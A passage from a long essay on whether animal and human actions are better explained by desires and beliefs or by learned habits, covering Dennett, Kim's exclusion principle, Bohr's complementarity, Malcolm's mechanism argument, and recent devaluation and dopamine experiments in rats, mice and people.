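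Heyes finds Dennett's position more coherent than Griffin's, but she complains that neither explains when we should *not* use intentional language. Dennett recommends it for things that natural selection has designed well, but also advises researchers to use a mechanical explanation whenever they have one. These two recommendations conflict for many simple instincts. For example, natural selection has produced bees that usefully remove dead bees from the hive, but they do it in response to oleic acid from the corpse. Dennett prefers the mechanical description here. According to Heyes, he also thinks it inappropriate to describe complex laboratory-trained behaviour in intentional terms, even when learning theory has trouble explaining it. She sees no principle behind these judgements.

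She also worries that talk of beliefs and desires makes us forget how animals differ from us. For example, psychologists came to assume that animals learn from one another by sight, even when studying rodents that were nearly blind. Awkward technical language may help prevent such mistakes. In experiments around 1940, people who had to make a pendulum were slow to realise that they could use a pair of pliers as the weight, but realised it quickly when the pliers were labelled "heavy object".

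Dennett could reply that researchers should use whichever description predicts best, and that we should expect animals with poor eyesight to have different beliefs from ours. That would answer the objection about rodents, but it would not satisfy anyone who agrees with Davidson that a desire has to cause what it explains, since on Dennett's view two different mechanisms that produce the same pattern of behaviour would equally justify saying that the rat wants sugar.

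### Where the learning history runs out

Gordon Foxall, who studies consumer behaviour, combines Dennett's intentional stance with Skinner's psychology in what he calls intentional behaviourism. He first explains behaviour by past reward and present circumstances, and adds beliefs and desires only where that explanation fails.

When a shopper picks an unfamiliar coffee in a shop she has never visited, a behaviourist has the same trouble as with Dennett's example of the robber, because nobody can say which of her past choices explain this one. Foxall would let us say that she wants strong coffee and believes this one is strong, as long as this fits what we do know about her history and surroundings.

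Foxall argues that intentional language does more than fill gaps in the record of a shopper's past. It also describes how a person understands their own act, which a description of behaviour and its consequences cannot do. Such a description stays true if we replace one name for a thing with another. A history of Oedipus's dealings with Jocasta is equally a history of his dealings with his mother, so we can't learn from it alone what he thought he was doing when he married her. If beliefs and desires only filled gaps, the two explanations would not both be true of the same act, and the intentional one would disappear as we learned more about the shopper's past.

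This gives intentional explanation a lasting role, at least for people. Foxall is more cautious than a realist about the mind, because he treats beliefs and desires as part of an interpretation, not as causes revealed by experiment. But he most needs intentional explanations when little is known about the shopper's history, and the less we know about that history, the more combinations of belief and desire will fit it.

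### What is left for the second explanation?

The best-known challenge to compatibility comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. His principle of explanatory exclusion rules out two complete and independent explanations of the same event. Suppose neuroscience can fully explain why the rat's paw went down. If the rat's desire for sugar is something separate, it seems to have nothing left to do. We could say that the movement had two sufficient causes, like a man hit by two fatal bullets at once, but it would be very strange if every action were like this. (Norman Malcolm went further and argued that a complete neurophysiological explanation would exclude intentional explanation altogether.)

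Raymont (2003), in *Kim on Overdetermination, Exclusion and Nonreductive Physicalism*, describes Kim's main target as the view that the mind depends on the physical world but mental features aren't physical features. Kim argues that this view makes mental features causally irrelevant. Davidson is vulnerable to the argument because he holds that a desire is a brain event whose mental features fall under no strict laws.

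Kim's argument counts equally against behaviourist explanations. Past rewards can affect a rat now only through the changes they have left in its body. If the present state of its nervous system completely explains the movement, neither its past rewards nor its desires add anything to the explanation. So the argument cannot show that learned-response explanations are correct and intentional ones are not.

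Many replies to Kim claim that the two explanations explain different things. *Mental causation and the paradoxes of explanation*, for example, argues that mental and physical explanations do not in general explain the same phenomena. Dretske's theory can be used this way, since the physiologist explains the paw's movement and the reward history explains why C causes it. But Ludwig points out that neuroscience can also explain the wiring. The strengthened connection in *Aplysia* is an example. Given such an explanation, Kim can ask again what the belief contributes.

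Neil Campbell gives a more radical version of this reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* calls his version explanatory epiphenomenalism. He doubts that explanations by reasons work by identifying causes, and if they don't, they needn't compete with physical explanations. This avoids Kim's problem, but Campbell then needs another way to say which of her desires Joan acted on when she went to the kitchen.

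Campbell and Moore (2009), in *On Kim's exclusion principle*, conclude that none of the standard versions of the reply entirely succeeds. But they also think Kim can keep his principle only if he gives up his long-standing criticism of the view that the mind is physical but not reducible.

A better reply is that the two explanations aren't independent. Ludwig asks why his computer doesn't sink through his desk. One answer is that the desk is solid, and another describes the electrostatic forces where the two surfaces meet. These answers don't compete, because the desk's microstructure explains its solidity. An intentional explanation could likewise be true alongside a neurophysiological one if the nervous system explains how the animal comes to have its beliefs and desires. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* notes that Kim admits he has no account of what makes an explanation "complete" and "independent",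 so it is hard to say exactly how close the connection has to be.

Ludwig thinks reasons can affect our movements only if there is a lawlike correlation between types of reason and types of physical state. Davidson denied that there is one. We may never find such a correlation for something as complicated as Joan's wish to avoid a guest, but it is easier to see what one would look like for a rat. In the associative-cybernetic model, the rat's evaluation of sugar sends a signal that helps to produce the press. If its desire for sugar *is* that evaluation, the desire is one of the causes that a complete physiology would describe.

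## Complementarity in Bohr's sense

If a rat's desire for sugar is one of the causes that a complete physiology would describe, both explanations of its lever press can be true at once. Niels Bohr's idea of complementarity also keeps both descriptions, but the conditions needed to use one rule out using the other at the same time.

### Position and momentum

Classical physics predicts where a body will go from its position and momentum at a given time. Momentum is roughly a body's amount of motion, and its total stays constant when bodies collide without outside interference. Measuring either the position or the momentum of a billiard ball doesn't prevent anyone from measuring the other.

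Bohr (1950), in *On the Notions of Causality and Complementarity*, first published in 1948, argues that physicists need evidence about both position and momentum to say everything they can about objects as small as electrons, but can't get both from one experimental arrangement. To locate an electron, they need equipment that stays in place, such as a rigid screen with a slit in it. The electron exchanges momentum with this equipment, and nobody can keep track of how much. An arrangement that does keep track of momentum can't also give a precise record of where the electron was at each moment.

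Halvorson (2025), in *Niels Bohr*, explains that for Bohr an electron's position and momentum can't be defined at the same time. "Position" has a clear meaning only relative to a fixed frame, and "momentum" only for a system isolated enough for the conservation law to apply to it. Bohr thought it was misleading to say that we can't know both, because this suggests that the electron has both and we are merely ignorant of one. In 1927 he argued about the limit with Werner Heisenberg, who had presented it as a result of measurements disturbing the electron.

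Many later physicists and philosophers rejected Bohr's views, and Halvorson's essay is partly a defence of them. We can apply the idea to behaviour without settling who is right about electrons, but we have to find two arrangements that exclude each other.

### Saying "I will"

Bohr thought people were already familiar with complementarity from their own minds. Halvorson gives the example of deliberating and deciding, which you can't do at the same time. William James compared introspection to trying to turn up a gas lamp quickly enough to see what the darkness looks like.

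Bohr argues briefly that the situations in which we experience freedom of will are incompatible with those in which we can reasonably attempt a causal analysis of our minds. When we say "I will", we "renounce explanatory argumentation".

On Halvorson's reading, Bohr thought that causal explanation needs a line between the person describing and the thing described. People who examine their own minds can't keep this line in one place, because the examining is part of what they are examining. Bohr used to illustrate this with someone feeling their way through a dark room with a stick. They use the stick to explore the room when they grip it firmly, but it becomes something to explore when they hold it loosely. He didn't mean that quantum physics leaves room for free will by making the brain unpredictable. In 1937 he had rejected the idea that atomic physics could directly decide between free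 will and causal necessity.

This is hard to apply to the rat because "I will" isn't an explanation. Someone who says "I will have the soup" is announcing a decision. "She had the soup because she was cold" is an intentional explanation, which an observer, such as a waiter, could give. So Bohr contrasts deciding with explaining, whereas the dispute about the lever is between two explanations.

Bohr is even briefer about biology, saying only that people use mechanistic and vitalistic arguments "in a typically complementary manner". Vitalists held that living things contain some force beyond physics and chemistry, but Bohr didn't want to add such a force. According to Halvorson, Bohr's father, the physiologist Christian Bohr, thought that physics and chemistry could explain a great deal about organisms but that biologists still couldn't do without the language of purpose, and Niels inherited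 this attitude.

In his 1933 article "Light and Life", Bohr suggested what the excluded arrangement in biology might be. An experimenter who tried to trace the part played by every atom in an animal would kill it. Even if that is true, a learned-response explanation requires only a record of what the rat did and what followed, which an experimenter can make without killing the rat.

### The loose sense

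Other writers used the word "complementary" for something much weaker. Golightly (1952), in *Mind–Body, Causation and Correlation*, describes accounts of human behaviour that treat physical and psychological concepts as "alternative or complementary" descriptions of the same subject. He traces the idea to Bohr and quotes him on mutually exclusive experimental arrangements, but two vocabularies can describe the same subject without such arrangements.

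Donald MacKay, a British scientist who worked on the brain, gives a good example of this in *Man as a Mechanism* (1960). A ship signals to the shore with a lamp. A physicist could describe the flashes without mentioning a message, and do it so completely that someone else could reproduce the signal. A trained signaller watching the same flashes sees that the ship is in trouble. The signaller hasn't detected anything the physicist missed. MacKay calls it "nothing-buttery" to conclude that there is nothing there but light. He thinks mental activity and brain activity are two aspects of one thing in a similar way, so neither causes the other.

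The two descriptions of the signal are complementary only in the loose sense that both are useful. The signaller can time the flashes while reading the message. The pattern of flashes also determines the message for anyone who knows the code, whereas an electron's position doesn't determine its momentum. Haas (1983), in *Complementarity and Christian Thought*, distinguishes MacKay's version from Bohr's because MacKay based his on logic rather than quantum experiments.

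MacKay also tried to distinguish complementary statements from contradictory ones. *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay* (Norman, 2004) discusses an example in which two points have the same coordinates but are not in the same place. This is a contradiction if both points lie in one plane, but not if one is above the other in a third dimension. MacKay concluded that when experience supports both sides of an apparent contradiction, we have probably overlooked a dimension.

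This is sensible advice, but someone still has to find the dimension. If one researcher says that a rat pressed the lever because it wanted sugar, and another says that it would have pressed the lever even if it hadn't wanted sugar, calling their claims complementary doesn't reconcile them.

### Looking for the exclusion

The strict sense doesn't seem to apply to the rat. It would require that finding out what the rat wants prevent us from finding out what past reward has trained it to do, or the other way round. But in one study, an experimenter can decide how many rewards each rat earns and then use outcome devaluation to decide whether it still likes the food. One rat can't be both lightly and heavily trained on the same lever, but those are two values of one quantity, like two positions of an electron. Bohr's exclusion is between two different quantities, and here the experimenter controls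 both.

The final test involves something a little like Bohr's exclusion. Because the test delivers no food, the presses begin to weaken what the rat has learned, so testing for the desire alters the learning. But the experimenter can estimate this effect from the rats that still like the food, whereas in Bohr's case nobody can control the exchange of momentum, even in principle.

Massin (2006), in *Complementarity cannot resolve the emergence–reduction debate*, raises another problem in reply to the philosopher Rom Harré, who wanted to extend Bohr's principle to all the sciences. As Massin describes it, the principle requires that the procedures that reveal the two sets of properties be incompatible, and that the two descriptions together be complete, so that there is nothing else to know about the thing.

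Suppose a biologist studies an organism's anatomy in the laboratory and its behaviour in the wild. Massin asks how she knows that it is the same organism. She may recognise its shape, or have followed it from one place to the other, but then she knows something about it besides the two complementary descriptions. If she knew nothing else, she would have no better reason to connect them than to connect the blue of the sky with the rumbling of the subway. Massin invents the "rumblue", which is blue in sunny conditions and rumbles underground. We never observe both properties in the same conditions, and we know nothing else about the rumblue, so it meets both requirements for complementarity.

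A defender of complementarity could drop the second condition, since nobody thinks that a rat's wants and learned responses are all there is to know about it. But Massin argues that dropping it brings back the question of how each description relates to the thing it describes. For the rat, this is the question that complementarity was supposed to replace. If we can follow one animal with one nervous system through its training and its test, we can also ask how that nervous system produces both the animal's wants and its habits. The associative-cybernetic model is an attempt to answer this question.

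### The man on the ladder

Norman Malcolm thought that the explanations do exclude each other for an observer, but his reason was that only one can be true. In *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968), he imagines a man climbing a ladder to get back his hat, which has blown onto a roof. He also imagines a future theory of the nervous system that gives sufficient causes for every human movement, apart from those caused by outside forces, and never mentions desires or intentions. Malcolm argues that if this theory completely explains the man's movements, he would have climbed the ladder in exactly the same way even if he hadn't wanted his hat, so his wanting it would explain nothing.

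Malcolm doesn't think the theory would disprove the principle behind the ordinary explanation. If a man wants his hat, believes he has to climb a ladder to get it, and has nothing to put him off, he will climb. Malcolm holds that this is true because of what "want" means, so no experiment could refute it. Science could only show that it never applies to anyone, because there are no wants or intentions.

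The weak step is the claim about what the man would have done without the desire. If he hadn't wanted the hat, his brain would presumably have been in a different state, and he might have stayed on the ground. The theory could be complete and still predict this. Malcolm considers a version of this reply in which the intention is identical with a brain state, but he rejects it as meaningless, partly because checking it would involve looking for the intention's location in the brain.

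But the reply requires only that the movement depend on the desire, as it does in lightly trained rats, not that the intention have a location. A complete physiology of these rats would have to explain why their lever pressing depends on whether they like the food, and couldn't show that it doesn't.

Williamson (1988), in *Mechanism and Rationality*, defends Malcolm's conclusion with a different example. A man raises his arm, and we assume he is signalling to a waiter. Then a neurophysiologist tells us that a freak epileptic discharge in the man's brain made the muscles contract. We would stop saying he was signalling, or that he had done anything at all. Williamson argues that it would make no difference if the neurophysiologist gave us twenty volumes about nerve pathways instead of a short report about a seizure.

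I think it could make a great deal of difference.

The seizure would have raised the man's arm whether or not he wanted a waiter, so it displaces the intention as the explanation. Some of the twenty volumes might describe how he noticed his empty glass and came to want another drink. *How is mechanism conceivable?* (2012) addresses the related question of whether a neurophysiological account of behaviour has to be mechanistic.

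Malcolm admits in a postscript that he hasn't proved that the two explanations are incompatible. But he points out that if they are, and mechanism is true, then nobody can state that it is true, because stating a theory is an intentional act. Other people can say that I am unconscious even though I can't, but on Malcolm's view nobody could consistently assert mechanism, except perhaps about everyone other than themselves.

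He doesn't claim that this makes mechanism false. The paradox also depends on his earlier argument, because if a complete physiology is compatible with people having intentions, they can assert mechanism without difficulty. Still, the idea that we can't treat ourselves quite as we treat other people may have some merit.

### Predicting your own decision

MacKay argues for this without assuming any conflict between brain science and intentions. He supposes that a scientist knows everything about the brain of a man who is about to make a decision, and can calculate what will happen next. The scientist writes a description of the man's brain and shows it to him.

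If the description is about the part of the man's brain that controls his breathing, reading it may change his breathing. The scientist can allow for this and write something that will be correct once the man has read it. MacKay thinks this can't work for the part of the brain that will store the description. If the description gives the present state of that part, the man will make it out of date by believing it. If it gives the state that part will be in afterwards, it isn't correct yet. So the man would be wrong to believe the description, although the scientist can be right to believe it as long as he doesn't share it.

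MacKay concludes that the scientist's description isn't "the truth", since the truth is something anyone would be right to believe. This doesn't follow. "Sam doesn't know about his party" can be true, although Sam can't come to believe it without making it false. The description may likewise be true but of no use to the man.

A prediction of a choice also differs from a full description of a brain. Suppose your sister tells you that you will accept a job, having allowed for how you will react to hearing her prediction. You could believe her and still accept the job, and her prediction would be correct.

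The better argument is that even a reliable prediction of what you will do can't replace deciding whether to do it. A woman who has smoked a cigarette after her morning coffee every day for years can accept her doctor's prediction that she will smoke one today because the coffee has come to trigger it. But if she is wondering whether to smoke, "I probably will" doesn't answer her question. She would no longer be making a decision if she treated the prediction as settling the matter. While she is still deciding, it is one more fact to take into account, and perhaps a reason to leave the packet at home. This is one way to understand Bohr's remark that we are both actors and spectators in life.

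This exclusion is much narrower than the one in physics because it affects only the woman, and only while her decision is open. Her doctor can study her habits and her reasons at the same time, and she can do the same tomorrow. According to Halvorson, in Bohr's physics, choosing to describe a system by its location destroys the conditions for giving it a definite momentum, for every observer.

It also doesn't make intentional explanation and learned response mutually exclusive. "I'll smoke, because I want to and I always do what I want" is a prediction from her desires, and it is no better as a way of deciding than a prediction from learned response. So the exclusion is between making a decision and predicting it, whichever explanation the prediction uses. Intentional explanation is more closely connected with the decision, because it usually cites the reasons she was weighing. But citing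 those reasons to explain what she did is not part of deciding, even when she does it herself.

This first-person view is closer to the Danish philosopher Harald Høffding, who influenced Bohr, than to Bohr himself. According to Halvorson, Høffding seems to have thought that causes determine everything as seen from outside, and that the feeling of freedom belongs to our own point of view. Bohr never accepted that determinism was ultimately true.

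### Animals that don't deliberate

If a rat never asks itself what to do, a prediction of what it will do can't interfere with its deliberation. Even a rat that uses a model of the world may work out what would happen if it pressed the lever without also predicting whether it will press it. Extending the first-person argument to rats would require evidence that they can do both.

Without such evidence, both explanations of the lever press are observers' descriptions, and observers can investigate the rat's desires and its training together. Strict complementarity then doesn't apply, and they still have to find out whether this rat's pressing depends on its wanting sugar.

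The same is true of much of what people do. Someone who runs for the last bus without thinking about it, as in Butterfill's example, can't predict her decision instead of making it. She could do that only if she slowed down and wondered whether catching the bus was worth it.

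## Do habits and intentions come apart in experiments?

Researchers need working tests of whether an action depends on what someone wants, and the standard ones have revealed surprisingly few habits in people. This is a problem for the partition view, which is true only if habits are a distinct kind of behaviour. Some of the best recent evidence for that view comes from mice, which seem to have a way of learning that depends on repetition and not directly on reward.

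### Learning by repetition

Thorndike thought that repetition alone strengthens a response. The error-correcting rule for reward does not include this effect, but in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found a signal in the mouse brain that could produce roughly the effect Thorndike described.

In one experiment, mice began each trial by poking their noses into a central port, where they heard a burst of overlapping tones. Water was available at a port on one side if most of the tones were low, and on the other side if most were high. The researchers measured dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, in two parts of the striatum. In the lower front part, dopamine rose when a mouse got water and dipped when it got none. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, dopamine hardly responded to water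 but rose when the mouse turned towards one of the side ports.

Greenstreet and colleagues argue that the signal in the tail is an action prediction error, which is the gap between the action a mouse takes and how strongly its situation predicted that action. The rule for an action that the mouse has just taken is

A becomes A + e(1 − A)

*A* is the strength of the link between a sound and the action, 1 means the mouse took the action, and *e* is the learning rate, which was 0.01 in most of the simulations. Suppose the link between high tones and turning left has a strength of 0.20. The mouse hears high tones and turns left, so the error is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. The link grows by a hundredth of that, to 0.208. If the mouse turns left at the same sound another hundred times, the strength reaches about 0.71 and the error shrinks to 0.29.

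This has the same form as the rule for reward, but without R, the size of the reward. The result is the same whether or not the mouse gets any water, so the researchers call this learning value-free. They also set negative errors to zero, because they never saw dopamine in the tail dip when a mouse acted. In this version, turning right does not weaken the link between the sound and turning left.

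If the signal is an action prediction error, it should shrink as the sounds come to predict the mouse's choices. It shrank between the first and last training sessions in nine mice, and changes in how fast or sharply the mice turned did not explain this. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the signal grew again, even though the mice were making a familiar movement. Giving the mice more or less water than they expected did not significantly change the signal.

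The researchers also used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum while mice were choosing a port, on trials where the sound favoured one side. Over a session, the mice became biased towards that side. Triggering the release when they reached the side port did not have this effect. The mice also did not prefer a place where they received the stimulation, as they probably would have if it had felt like a reward.

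A system that only repeats past actions cannot discover which ones work. In the researchers' model, an animal with only this system kept choosing left and right at random. It needed a second system that learned from reward. Once that system began to favour the correct side, the repetition system strengthened the same choices and gradually took them over. The mice fitted this pattern. Silencing neurons in the tail region had no significant effect early in training, but a growing one once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65 per cent of the time. The researchers also destroyed this region in eleven mice before training. These mice learned more slowly than ten controls and never became as accurate.

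This is good evidence for a separate mechanism that could produce habits. It's less clear that these mice had habits in the sense that matters for the partition view. The researchers changed how much water a choice earned, but they did not make the mice value the water less and then test their choices without giving them any. The theory predicts that the mice would keep choosing in the same way after such devaluation.

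The other system in the model also isn't much like an intention. It relies on stored values, which devaluation doesn't change directly. Greenstreet and colleagues connect this system with goal-directed control, but their experiments mainly separate two ways of learning a response, neither of which requires the mouse to want water.

Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail also responds to threats, such as loud sounds and puffs of air. Greenstreet and colleagues saw these responses in the same mice, and suggest that different groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals. If they are wrong, the tail signal will need a more complicated explanation than the rule above.

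### Practice without habits

If people form habits as rats are thought to, the more they have practised an action, the less they should adjust it when they stop wanting its outcome. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to find this in 2009. Their participants pressed keys to earn two kinds of food, for either one day or three, and then ate one of the foods until they wanted no more of it. Those with one day of practice pressed less for that food afterwards, while those with three days kept pressing.

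Later attempts to repeat this result failed. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which extra training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation. Two closely followed Tricomi's method, two used tasks in which people acted to avoid something unpleasant, and the fifth measured how often people mistakenly responded for an outcome that had lost its value. Eva Pool and colleagues, who tested people at several sites, and Rani Gera and colleagues, who tested people in a brain scanner, also found that extra training made no difference.

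Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) tried the other standard test in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. Over three days, students pressed keys to earn coins when shapes appeared on a screen. During training, each second with a press had a 60 per cent chance of producing coins, and a second without one produced nothing. One shape appeared for 24 two-minute blocks of training and another for six. In the test, the chance with a press stayed at 60 per cent, but a second without a press now had a 90 per cent chance of producing coins. A student who pressed every second of a block could therefore expect about 72 rewards, compared with about 108 for one who never pressed.

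In the first experiment, 50 students pressed in about 90 per cent of seconds during training. In the test, this fell to 38 per cent for the shape with more practice and 36 per cent for the other. A second experiment with 57 students found no effect of practice either. When the researchers looked only at each student's first test in the first experiment, they saw a hint that practice had made pressing more persistent, but they did not see it again when they repeated the experiment with 147 students.

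Some students kept pressing when it cost them coins, but they tended to be the ones who still thought that pressing produced coins. They were acting sensibly on a false belief, so an intentional explanation fits them well. A researcher who looked only at how often they pressed would have called the pressing a habit.

Long practice doesn't always produce habits in rats. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025) found that rats trained on two alternating levers still adjusted their behaviour when a reward was devalued after fifteen sessions, if rewards had been scarce during training.

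### What a failure to change can show

In the usual tests, researchers infer a habit from a null result (the absence of a difference), a weakness that worried Balleine and Dezfouli. It is like concluding that your neighbour is out because she hasn't answered the doorbell. That's a reasonable guess, but she might be asleep, or the bell might be broken.

Small experiments make this worse because they can easily miss a real difference. If researchers count every failure to find a difference as a habit, then the fewer animals they test, the more habits they will seem to find.

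Pool's and Gera's teams both found that most participants did not adjust their pressing after devaluation, even when they had practised for only one day. They concluded that the task produces habits so quickly that more practice can't add much. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, thought it more likely that the devaluation had failed. Someone who has eaten enough of a snack may still want to earn more of it to take home, or may think that a good participant collects as much as possible. Some people may also have stopped eating before they were full because they were embarrassed or wanted to leave.

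Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had 107 students press keys to earn gold bars and diamonds on a screen, both of which increased their payment at the end. Fifty-five students practised for one day and 52 for three. The researchers then told them that one of the two items would now reduce their payment. Both groups pressed much less for that item, and the amount of practice made no significant difference.

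The researchers had predicted that a statistical sorting of the students would produce a single, goal-directed group. It produced two groups, with 71 students who adjusted strongly and 36 who adjusted less. Habit theory predicts that students with more practice will adjust less, but the second group contained 24 of the 55 students with one day of practice and only 12 of the 52 with three days. The extra practice may have made the later instructions easier to understand.

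Students who changed their pressing less tended to rate the devalued outcome as less unpleasant. The correlation between how well devaluation had worked and how much a student's pressing changed was 0.32. Using similar measures, the researchers found correlations of 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's. These fairly weak correlations support the claim that researchers have mistaken some goal-directed actions for habits, but they don't show that everyone who kept pressing still wanted the food.

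The failure to find habits in people is also a null result. Three days of practice may be too little, or people may form habits but be able to suppress them when they have time to think. In Molinero's first experiment, the data were about seven times more likely if extra practice had no effect than if it made pressing more persistent. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference, but the students may still have formed habits that the test couldn't detect.

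In *Stimulus control of habits*, Turner and Balleine (2023) looked for a positive sign of habit in 20 rats. The rats had two levers that produced the same sucrose pellets. For some of the rats, the left lever worked only during a noise with a steady light, and the right lever only during clicks with a flashing light. The researchers then made half the rats ill after they had eaten the pellets, and tested all the rats without giving them pellets.

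The rats that now disliked the pellets pressed about as much as the others. They also mostly pressed the correct lever for each signal, so they weren't simply confused. Because both levers had produced the same pellets, a rat could not have known which lever to press from the thought of a pellet alone.

In a second experiment with 23 rats, one of the signals became unreliable, so that presses during it could earn pellets only half the times it appeared. Devaluation now reduced pressing during the unreliable signal but not during the reliable one. Neither a general loss of memory nor a failure to make the rats dislike the pellets would explain this, because the same rats responded differently to the two signals in the same test. The experiment is therefore some of the best behavioural evidence for the partition view.

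The evidence is still not conclusive. The rats could have chosen the correct lever because they had learned that the left lever brings pellets during the noise. The claim that they ignored the value of the pellets depends on finding no difference between two small groups. Turner and Balleine also point out that the rats may have come to dislike the taste of the pellets but kept working for something else about them, such as relief from hunger.

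### Too little time to think

If people can suppress their habits, the habits might show when they are hurried. In 2019, Robert Hardwick and colleagues tested this by training people to make a particular response to each stimulus, then changing which response was correct. People often made the old response when they had only about 0.3 to 0.6 seconds to prepare, but usually avoided it when they had longer. Extra practice of the old response made people more likely to repeat it, but only when they were hurried.

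Unlike devaluation, Hardwick's test adds time pressure and changes the correct response. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) compared the two tests after identical training and under the same time pressure.

Over six sessions, participants made 1,440 choices for a character called Sam, who wanted to volunteer for four organisations, each shown as a coloured building. They learned whether Sam should phone each organisation or cycle to it. Two buildings led to pictures of faces and two to pictures of landscapes.

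At the start of the final test, 29 participants learned that Sam was bored of either people or nature, so they now had to ignore the buildings that led to the unwanted pictures. Another 28 learned instead that two of the buildings now required the opposite response from before. Everyone had to respond when a tone sounded, and saw the building between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds beforehand.

With less than half a second to prepare, participants were right about 89 per cent of the time for buildings whose correct response had stayed the same, but only 64 per cent of the time for those whose correct response had changed. Guessing alone would have lowered both figures, so the old responses probably interfered. When participants had more than 1.1 seconds, they made the old response less often, by about 28 percentage points.

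Devaluation gave a very different result. Even with the least time, participants held back on about 83 per cent of trials with unwanted pictures. When they had more time, they responded slightly more often for these pictures, the opposite of what the researchers expected. This was largely because two participants seemed to be doing the reverse of what they were told.

These raw figures are misleading, because hurried participants also held back more often when they should have responded. Rafei and colleagues calculated an index that compares responses to wanted and unwanted pictures. It is 0 for someone who always responds to the wanted pictures and never to the others, and 1 for someone who responds equally often to both. The index fell from 0.38 at the shortest preparation time to 0.32 at the longest. A similar index for the participants with changed responses fell from 0.50 to 0.10. Both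 groups looked more habitual when hurried, but the effect was much smaller for devaluation.

Some participants may have responded for unwanted pictures because they had forgotten which buildings led to them. The average score on a test of this knowledge fell from 93 per cent in the first session to 79 per cent before the final test. Participants who knew less tended to look more habitual, but this relationship was statistically significant only when the researchers excluded the two unusual participants. The researchers corrected mistakes before the final test, but knowledge that has just been relearned may be hard to use in half a second.

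The tests also require different kinds of control. After devaluation, participants only have to do nothing, but when the correct response changes, they have to replace one key press with another. In 2025 Yue Du and Adrian Haith argued that preparing the wrong response and failing to hold a response back are separate habits, and that the second may take far more practice to form. Molinero's students also had only to stop pressing, which could explain why she found no effect of practice.

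The changed responses are evidence that old learning can interfere with new learning. They are weaker evidence that people act regardless of what they want, because participants wanted to respond correctly throughout and nothing they could earn had lost its value. The study had no group with little practice, so it can't show how much the six practice sessions contributed to the errors.

### Chosen and dictated key presses

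Researchers also look for two kinds of action by comparing what people learn when they choose an action with what they learn when a cue prompts it. According to ideomotor theory, people select a movement by thinking of its effects, so they first have to learn which effects follow which movements.

In 2007 Arvid Herwig, Wolfgang Prinz and Florian Waszak tested whether this learning depends on how people come to act. One key produced a high tone and another a low tone. Some participants freely chose which key to press, while others pressed the key indicated by a stimulus. Later, the tones became signals to press the keys. Some participants had to press the key that had produced the tone before, and others had to press the opposite key.

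Participants who had freely chosen which key to press responded faster when a tone called for the key that had produced it. Those who had followed stimuli showed no such advantage, although their key presses had produced tones in the same way. Herwig and his colleagues concluded that people link a movement to its effect when they act on an intention, but to the preceding stimulus when they respond to one. This closely resembles the distinction between response-outcome (R-O) and stimulus-response (S-R) associations.

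But the result for stimulus-based action is another null result, and Roland Pfister, Andrea Kiesel and Joachim Hoffmann challenged it in 2011. They also trained people with stimuli that dictated each key press, but in their test people could choose either key when they heard a tone. People tended to choose the key that had produced the tone, which suggests that they had learned the connection after all.

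The difference may therefore be in whether people *use* what they have learned about an action's effects, not in whether they learn it. There would still be two ways of controlling an action, but both would be intentional in the ordinary sense, since someone who presses the left key in response to a stimulus is still trying to follow the experimenter's instructions.

### One system or two?

Bernhard Hommel thinks psychologists should stop dividing actions into intentional and automatic ones. In 2017 he and Reinout Wiers argued that there is no good evidence of human action that is independent of intention. They proposed a single system in which people represent actions by their effects and select them by criteria that depend on what they intend. In their view, a stimulus that seems to trigger a key press automatically does so only because the participant has agreed to do the task.

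Jan De Houwer and Agnes Moors also think that researchers have been too quick to see habits. An apparent habit may serve a goal that the researchers didn't consider, such as earning a snack to eat later. Or people may be pursuing a current goal using outdated information. Moors adds that goal-directed processes can be fast, so a quick response isn't necessarily a habit. She doesn't rule out stimulus-response links, but she thinks goals usually explain what people do.

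Suppose you move your forks to a different drawer, and the next day you reach for the old one. On a two-system theory, the sight of the kitchen may have triggered a practised movement. On a single-system theory, you wanted a fork and relied on old information about where to find one. Both theories can also explain why you would make this mistake more often in a hurry, since on the single-system theory the new location may take longer to recall.

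Supporters of the single-system theory could explain away any apparent habit by suggesting another goal or an old belief. Bennett warned against inventing a new desire and belief for each piece of behaviour in this way. Supporters need evidence of the goal or belief that doesn't come from the action they want to explain. The students' ratings in Vázquez-Millán's experiment and their judgements about coins in Molinero's provide such evidence, and both favour the single-system explanation for at least some apparent habits.

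Better evidence would come from cases in which people have no use for the outcome. If you open the old drawer only when you want a fork, outdated information is enough to explain it. If you also open it when you have come in just to fill the kettle, it is much harder to find a goal that explains why.

Researchers would need to check that people know what an action will produce, don't want that result, and would lose something they care about by acting. Two-system theories predict that some people will still act when the practised stimulus appears, and more often after more practice. If such actions disappear once researchers properly measure what people want and expect, one system would probably be enough to explain the behaviour.

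The same approach could help explain mistakes under time pressure. Eike Buabang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that people make these mistakes because they rely on old information about which actions produce which outcomes. Researchers could test this by giving people 0.3 seconds either to act or to say what an action will produce. If their predictions are as out of date as their actions, Buabang's explanation is probably right. If they predict the outcome correctly but still make the old response, their expectations can't be causing it.

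Brain activity might also reveal whether someone is anticipating an outcome. Stein, Ruge and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain and goal-directed behavior*, scanned 59 people who earned pictures of houses or faces. Before each picture appeared, activity in part of the left prefrontal cortex carried information about which kind was coming. In some of this area, the stronger that information was, the more people adjusted to devaluation. The researchers describe this result as preliminary, and this type of scan is too slow to follow a decision that takes a fraction of a second. But with a reliable measure of anticipation, researchers would no longer have to infer its absence from a failure to adjust to devaluation.

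An experiment on mice could combine devaluation with Greenstreet's method. Researchers could train mice to earn two different drinks, and use dopamine stimulation to strengthen the link between one sound and one choice. They could then put the mice off the drink that this choice earns, check that they no longer want it, and test them without giving them either drink. If these mice still made the choice more often than mice without the stimulation, it would be very hard to explain the difference by a goal. If devaluation removed the difference, the stimulation probably changed what the mice expected to get.

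## How far agency reaches among living things

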